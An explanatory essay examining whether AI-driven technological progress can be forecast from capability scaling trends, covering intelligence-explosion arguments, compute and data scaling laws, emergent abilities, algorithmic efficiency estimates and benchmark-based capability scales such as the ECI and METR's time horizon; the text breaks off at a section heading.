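# Whether the speed of AI-driven technological progress can be forecast from the rate of capability scaling

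## The question and the argument behind it

Technological progress, the growth in what a society can make and do, is hard to predict because discoveries come irregularly and their size is hard to measure. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) looks more orderly because, for more than a decade, AI systems have improved along trends that can be plotted and extrapolated. Many forecasters therefore reason that, since AI capability grows at a known rate, they can use that rate to predict how fast science, industry and the physical economy will change.

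Capability means how well an AI system performs tasks. Developers produce it mostly by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples or score well on practice problems. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates of about 2 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, which is a ten-thousandfold increase in four years. Researchers measure the resulting gains in capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On one benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than random guessing, and eighteen months later the best models outscored people with doctoral training in those subjects.

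### Who has made the claim, and how far each goes

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this reasoning to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected the curve of progress to turn vertical by 2025 at the latest. A century later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil generalized from computer chips in a similar way. He argued that any single technology levels off, but each successor climbs more steeply than the last, so total progress keeps growing exponentially.

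The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism rather than a trend line. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, raise it to that of a baby Newton for a little more money, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, far faster than any science had ever seen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, would also be better than humans at designing machines. He therefore expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human minds far behind. In 1962 Good gave no rate for this progress, though he guessed a date of 1978. He also acknowledged then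 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put numbers on the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He estimates that in the five to ten years after it arrives, biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress, a speed-up of about ten times. He bases this on an estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, frequently years later than they could have. For instance, biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that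 they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that more talent would make such discoveries sooner.

Amodei expects a speedup of about ten times rather than a hundred because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, although the first implies at least as high an average speed. The two views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay, because that delay takes up a smaller share of a longer period. The speedup would then depend on the period measured, even in one field and with one assumed level of AI. He calls all of this guesswork, and he rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

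Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, covers more ground and is vaguer about speed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes several loops. Researchers use AI to do faster AI research, and might come to do a decade's worth in a year or a month. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. And if people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres. About both the research and the robots Altman concludes only that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different", which is hard to dispute and hard to test. Fortune (2025) read the essay as a forecast of a slow, or at least slowish, "takeoff", the field's word for the point at which AI begins to improve itself. A year later the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the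 singularity is already here* (2026) credited him with a bolder view. (The singularity is an old name for the moment when technology changes too fast for human affairs to go on as before.)

Among these more recent writers, only MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research institute Forethought, base their case on growth rates. They write that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. They argue that once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined total will grow at closer to the AI rate and technological progress will speed up with it. They calculate that this would be enough for "a century in a decade", even allowing for diminishing returns to research. Amodei's estimate hardly depends on how fast AI is improving. He assumes a level of capability and asks what it could do, so a slower trend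 would delay his compressed century without lengthening it.

AI researchers have been split on the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in three survey rounds between 2016 and 2023, the typical respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this argument is broadly correct.

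### Three speeds

In these forecasts, "progress" can refer to three speeds. The first is how fast the models improve, which shows up in test scores within months. The second is how fast research produces new technology, which depends on experiments and equipment as well as thought. The third is how fast the physical economy changes as people, or robots, build the factories, power plants and machines that put a new technology to use. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours calls the extreme cases of these an intelligence explosion, a technological explosion and an industrial explosion.

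People who agree that all three could happen still disagree about the order and pace. 80,000 Hours describes one camp that expects AI research to speed itself up first, in a burst of three to twelve months, while daily life stays much the same until the burst ends. The other camp expects chips and robots to matter more than self-improving software, and all three speeds to rise gradually over five to twenty years. Both camps could accept the same benchmark results today and still disagree about what comes next.

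The step from better models to new technology has been studied less. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, discusses researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a population of superhuman AI systems would reach near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would make the systems much better very quickly. But how soon they could build such a spacecraft also depends on how hard it is to build, and hardly anyone has tried to work that out. A forecast of economic output doesn't answer the question either. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) ten times as fast as today's would be like a century of progress in a decade, but Epoch AI points out that even a hundredfold rise in world GDP would not show whether humans had reached other stars.

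### Levels, growth rates and acceleration

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 compounds this year, then 110, 121 and 133 in the next three. The *level* is the number of compounds tested each year, and the *growth rate* is a constant 10% a year. In these forecasts, *acceleration* means a rise in the growth rate, so the laboratory's output is not accelerating, even though it increases by more compounds each year. Output would accelerate if it grew by 10%, then 20%, then 40%, going from 100 compounds to 110, 132 and 185.

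People can easily mistake steady exponential growth for acceleration. Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true at every point on a curve with a constant growth rate, so the steep view ahead is not evidence that the growth rate is rising. Making a century of progress in a decade does require acceleration, because progress would have to become about ten times faster than it is now, though staying at that speed would require no further acceleration.

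A growth rate can also be stated as a *doubling time*, which is how long a quantity takes to double if the rate holds. At 10% a year, the doubling time is about 7.3 years. The choice between the two can change the impression a forecast makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of AI research effort at 25-fold a year or more and that of human researchers at 4% a year. They call AI's growth 600 times faster, since 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Stated as doubling times, the same two rates are about 2.6 months and 17.7 years, a ratio of roughly 80, which is also correct.

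An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an elasticity of 0.75 between research effort and the pace of research, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. At that value, a hundred times the effort gives only about thirty times the pace.

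### The inference in five premises

With these terms the argument from AI trends to the pace of technology comes apart into five premises:

1. The inputs to AI, chiefly compute, data and better algorithms, grow predictably.
2. Those inputs turn into capability by a stable rule.
3. Capability rises together across domains, so that one number can stand for all of them.
4. Capability turns into technology at a stable rate.
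5. The feedback from technology to AI is weak, or forecasters know its strength.

If all five hold, the forecast is a multiplication:

growth of technology ≈ growth of inputs × elasticity of capability to inputs × elasticity of technology to capability

In an invented example, inputs grow by 20% a year, a 1% rise in inputs raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the level of technology by 0.2%. Technology then grows by about 2% a year (20 × 0.5 × 0.2). The 20 comes from the predictable inputs, and the 0.5 and 0.2 come from the two stable conversion rules. The premise about feedback is needed because better technology might itself produce more chips or better algorithms. Input growth would then not stay at 20%, and the forecaster would have to account for the feedback instead of just multiplying the three numbers.

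The premise about domains lets "capability" mean the same thing in both elasticities. Capability has no natural unit, but this is harmless if a forecaster uses one scale throughout, because the scale cancels when the two elasticities are multiplied. A forecaster who takes the first elasticity from test scores in mathematics and coding, and the second from the record of human research teams, is using "capability" for two different quantities.

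Few forecasts need all five. Forecasting how well next year's models will do on a kind of task with a long record requires only predictable inputs and a stable rule for turning them into capability. Forecasting how much AI will cut the cost of writing software over the next two years also requires a conversion rate from capability to output in that trade. It doesn't require capability to rise evenly elsewhere, and it can leave out feedback if the effect is too weak to matter in two years.

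Forecasts of explosive change depend on the premises at the other end of the list. Research across a whole economy draws on many different skills, and a skill in which AI lags can hold up the rest. The conversion rate from capability to technology also has to hold at amounts of research effort far beyond any that people have observed. These forecasts differ in how much they depend on the feedback premise. Good's explosion depends entirely on feedback, with each generation of machines improving its successor by enough to keep the process going. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a software loop of that kind roughly even odds, but their forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade doesn't require one. In their conservative case, which has no such loop, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human total. Their forecast does require AI effort to reach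 that total and then to produce technology much as human effort does.

Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are fundamentally philosophical, about how technology changes over history, and that technical knowledge of AI does little to settle them. This claim seems too strong for the first two premises, which researchers can check against measurements every few months. It is closer to correct for the conversion of capability into technology, where the only historical examples involve human researchers.

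A forecast of explosive growth can tolerate larger errors in its inputs than a modest forecast can, if its margin is large enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim such a margin, arguing that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. This is true if the slowdown means that annual growth in AI effort falls from 2,400% to 24%, which is still six times the growth rate of the human research workforce. But if it means that the doubling time lengthens a hundredfold, from 2.6 months to about 21 years, AI effort would grow more slowly than the human workforce does now.

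## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

The argument's first two premises are that the inputs to AI grow predictably and that a stable rule relates those inputs to capability. The best-known candidate is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and training compute. Language models start with *pre-training*, in which they predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call the error in these predictions the *loss*, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the actual next token.

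*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in one of these inputs reduces the loss by the same proportion. A developer could therefore train some cheap models, fit the curve and estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it.

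Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which drew on training runs of more than 400 models, instead recommends increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's recipe makes the model 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer, while Hoffmann's makes both about 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute but had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the training text. Chinchilla beat it on a large range of tasks.

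The Kaplan team mostly trained small models, using the same number of tokens and the same training schedule for all of them. Later work supported their finding that loss falls smoothly with scale but not their advice on how to allocate compute, and developers who followed that advice built models that were too large for their data.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

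L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error of a model that has only N parameters. A sets the size of this term, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error from training on only D tokens, with B and β playing the same roles.

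The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so if the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The last two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.86. The model's typical (geometric average) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

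*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that these constants fit them badly. Rounding the exponents had distorted the formula, and the fitting program had stopped too early, which the Hoffmann team confirmed. With the corrected constants, the losses in the example become about 1.97 and 1.92.

This correction raises the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82, which shrinks Chinchilla's estimated gap above the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. The improvement left for scaling is therefore more than a third smaller than the original fit implied. In the new fit, the elasticity of that gap to compute is about −0.18 if the developer splits compute optimally, so halving the gap would take about fifty times the compute.

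Even the loss is harder to extrapolate than the smooth curves suggest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula predicts the loss of large models less accurately the more their compute exceeds that of the models used to fit it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute many researchers' failure to find reliable laws in small models to hyperparameters. These are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large each adjustment to the model should be. They could not fit a usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one, starting from models of only 4 million parameters. They still warn that small errors compound when a forecaster extrapolates the loss to much larger models.

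### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable skills

Forecasting technological progress requires knowing what a model can do, and no one can tell from a loss of 1.86 whether a model can debug a program. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On a task that requires such an ability, models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it, so a forecaster who had tested only the smaller models would have seen no improvement with scale.

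Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. Steady improvement on each step can then look like a sudden jump in the test score. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

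The mirage hypothesis only partly helps forecasters. Someone who knows the success rate per step can see progress that the test score does not show, but people who use AI usually need the whole problem solved. Converting the per-step rate into a final score also magnifies errors. A forecast of 95% per step when the true rate is 93%, for example, overstates the final score by 12 points. A gentler scoring rule does not always remove the jump, either. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Schaeffer himself argued in a later paper that the abilities of the largest models have remained hard to predict from scale. He attributes this to the usual accuracy score, which counts only whether the model's top choice is right and is therefore less closely tied to the loss.

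Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This fits a regularity that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 paper, which is that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. The requirement of the same data is a serious restriction, since developers can change their data from one generation to the next. The definition also leaves open at which loss a given ability will appear.

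### How often task scores follow a law

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found reliable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow a simple law. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use. The pattern could also change with the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, scores for one team's models followed a simple law while scores for another's rose and fell, although the two teams had used some of the same training data.

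Later results look better, partly because the studies measure something different. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts test accuracy directly from compute. Its forecasts were off by less than 3 percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit. However, the fit included only models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so it leaves out the range where an emergent ability would not yet be visible. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers 66 tasks and reports an average error of 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve and 1.99% for a neural network trained on the histories of many other models. Lourie, Hu and Cho instead tested whether a task follows a simple law. A task can fail that test and still have a small forecasting error, for example if its score hardly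 changes.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to forecast performance on problems where small models score zero and so show no trend to extrapolate. It gives the small models hints, which raise their scores above zero, and fits laws that predict the score from compute and the amount of help together. Setting the help to zero then forecasts how a larger model would score without hints. The laws fit the data closely, which suggests that some of what looks like sudden emergence is measurable in advance.

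Average performance across tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to 17 tasks, then converts each loss into accuracy and combines the results. It forecast an overall score of 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865. Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, may be easier to forecast for the same reason. But a research project may depend on one particular skill, and an accurate forecast of the average doesn't show which skills will improve.

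Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They gathered results for about 7,000 model versions and fitted a curve to the score that 98% of models with similar compute don't exceed. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period held for the next with a coverage error of under 2 percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the curve. The main test compared periods of about three months and stayed within the range of compute already observed. If algorithms made compute three times as effective each year, the gain over three months would be only about 30%, which such a test could easily miss. The result is therefore good evidence that the curve is stable over months, but much weaker evidence about what ten times the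 compute would do.

### Reinforcement learning

The laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann describe pre-training. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for a law of this stage. They found that the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, follows an S-shaped curve:

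gain in pass rate = (ceiling − starting pass rate) / (1 + (midpoint/compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. A hypothetical model with a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1 would pass 40% of the time at the midpoint. Ten times that compute would raise its pass rate to 56%, and another tenfold increase would add less than four points.

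Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a training run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The prediction covered only a doubling of compute, whereas Kaplan's team reported a trend in loss across seven orders of magnitude. The model was tested on new problems of the same kind as those it had trained on.

A long-range forecast depends most on the ceiling, which isn't fixed. When Khatri's team did the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. They also found that some training methods that look better at small scale are worse at large scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its experiments were too short to pin down the ceiling, so it models only the part of the curve before the gains level off. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference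 Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that studies disagree on the shape of the relationship. Some report pass rates that level off, while others report a loss that keeps falling as a power law. Both could be true of the same model, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the accuracy of such forecasts depends on the training problems and the subject of the test. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A scaling law that holds in the subject of training therefore can't be used as a law of general capability.

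Part of the recent gain from reinforcement learning also seems unlikely to repeat. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for this stage of training rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its successor o3. It could grow so fast because it started small. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. From that level, it can grow about 27-fold before it matches pre-training. After that, it can't keep growing much faster than the developer's total compute, so a forecaster who extends the recent rate of improvement may be extrapolating from a one-time catch-up.

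### Compute spent on answering

A developer can also improve results without further training by using more compute on each answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. A system can make many attempts in parallel and choose among them, revise one attempt repeatedly, or let the model determine how long to work on a problem.

Making more attempts in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but the gains are much smaller on real problems because they differ in difficulty. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, one model that Cheng and colleagues studied succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts before reinforcement learning. It solved only 34% of the problems within 1,024 attempts,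 whereas it would have solved practically all of them if each had offered a 3.8% chance. On most of the problems, therefore, it had almost no chance however often it tried. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it succeeded on 9.9% of single attempts and solved 51% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. To benefit, a user must be able to recognise the correct attempt, which is easy when the attempt is a program with a good set of tests and hard when it is a new theory in biology.

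Cost sets another limit. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over every later use, but must pay for answer-time compute on every question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that extra compute can become redundant, and that searching through many partial solutions sometimes takes far longer than a simple method for little gain. A score reached with heavy spending per question therefore shows what is possible at that price, and a forecast of how widely people will use the ability must also account for the price.

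Answer-time compute also weakens the link between capability and the size of the training run. Hoffmann's even split gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But a developer who expects to run a model many times has reason to train a smaller model on more text than that split calls for, because each answer costs less. Two models trained with the same compute may therefore differ in loss and in what they can do at a given price per answer.

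### How fast the inputs grow

Most estimates of growth in training compute have fallen between four- and fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.1-fold a year for notable models. The rate depends on which models are compared. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew ten-thousandfold in four years, or tenfold a year. The 4.1-fold estimate dates from 2024, and developers have since published little that outsiders could use to update it.

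If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and developers follow Hoffmann's split, both model size and training text must roughly double every year. Text could run short even if chips and electricity don't. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list a lack of high-quality data as one possible bottleneck, but they also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress helps developers get more out of the data they have.

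Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, is much harder to measure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had risen 22,000-fold for language models between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, also about 2.5-fold a year. Forecasters often round such figures to 3-fold. Other estimates are about 6-fold, 10-fold and 16- to 60-fold a year. Over three years, 3-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of 27, while 60-fold annual growth compounds to 216,000.

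Much of this spread depends on what the estimator holds fixed. Estimates based on matching an old model's loss capture only improvements in predicting text, while those based on matching its benchmark score also capture better data and reinforcement learning, so the apparent gain can be larger. Reaching a level that another developer has already reached can cost even less, because a small model can be trained on answers written by a larger one. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions to train models of 14 and 12 billion parameters. The cost of catching up can therefore fall much faster than the cost of advancing the frontier, and a forecast of new technology depends mainly on the frontier.

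The effects of better algorithms and more compute are also hard to separate in the historical record, because newer models tend to have both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten. If that correction applied to the whole 22,000-fold gain, the estimated annual gain would fall from 2.5-fold to about 2-fold.

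The companies that train the largest models have data that could settle some of these questions, but they have commercial reasons not to share it. Cunningham and colleagues name the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies as one of the biggest unknowns. They would also like to know how the companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its algorithmic gains secret, so estimates based on published methods may lag behind what the leading companies can do.

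### Why compute and algorithms cannot simply be multiplied

Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get *effective compute*. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Multiplying the two assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

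Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature contributed less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Multiplying the separate gains also overstated their combined effect, giving a 21.7-fold improvement when the actual figure was 7.9-fold.

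They then compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss falls along a steeper power law.

As a simplified example, suppose that an old algorithm's loss above its floor scales as compute to the power −0.10, a new one's scales as compute to the power −0.125, and the two losses start out equal. The compute saving then grows as compute to the power 0.2. The new algorithm is 10 times as efficient at 100,000 times the starting compute, and 100 times as efficient at ten billion times. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, measured algorithmic efficiency rises by about a third every year even if nobody invents anything.

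Extrapolating from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM by 2023. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's split between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Progress therefore looks rapid and continuing when measured from the LSTM, but very small when measured from an early transformer that already has a good split between model size and data.

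The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, so the large factors come from extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the tested range, a practice Lourie and colleagues warn about. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's, and it leaves out improvements in data. The 88% figure is therefore rough. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because it appears within the range the team tested.

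If that pattern extends to the largest models, the two inputs in the forecast are not independent, and a shortage of chips or power that halted growth in training compute would lower both. A forecaster who treated them as independent would lower the first factor from 4.1 to 1 but keep the second at 2.5, and so predict that effective compute would still grow 2.5-fold a year. That prediction would be too high, because some of the 2.5 came from running known algorithms at larger scale, and those gains would stop too unless new algorithms or better use of data replaced them.

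## How fast capability is growing and on what scale

To measure growth in capability itself, rather than in its inputs, forecasters need a scale that covers models from both 2023 and 2026. No single benchmark does, because weak models score near zero on a hard test and strong models get nearly everything right on an easy one. Most of the debate relies on two scales with a wider range, the composite Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

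### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They give each model one number for its ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They then assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with an ability of 2.5 scores 82%, one at 3 scores 95% and one at 3.5 scores 99%. Each equal step in ability adds less to the score, so progress on an old benchmark can seem to stall while models are still improving.

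The team estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as enough other models have scores on both models' benchmarks to show which is harder. The fit does not use dates or compute.

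The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

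The ECI is a stretched version of this scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) says the ECI is anchored at 130 for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the original fit, so 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 ECI points a year.

A single ability score is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. On one coding benchmark, their formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scale is least certain at the top, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks and the fit probably exaggerates how hard those benchmarks are.

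### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded or, where METR has no reliable times, usually an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve for each system:

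success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The length at which the same curve reaches 80% is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. The curve would put its 99% horizon at only 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Still, in this example the 50% horizon, the usual headline figure, is far longer than the tasks a user could hand over without checking the result.

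METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, corrects some common misreadings. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, 12 hours, not to how long the AI system works. AI systems usually finish much faster than people when they succeed, and a person who already knew the project would also need less time. The chance of success also varies between tasks at the 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

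GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's about three and a half hours. METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

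The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). It is based on only about 230 tasks, which start at one second and run no longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. METR takes this as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

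The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In its note, METR credited Opus 4.6 with success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails at trivial tasks, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks.

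The task lengths are often guesses as well. METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's note estimates that correcting for errors in task length might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on the other

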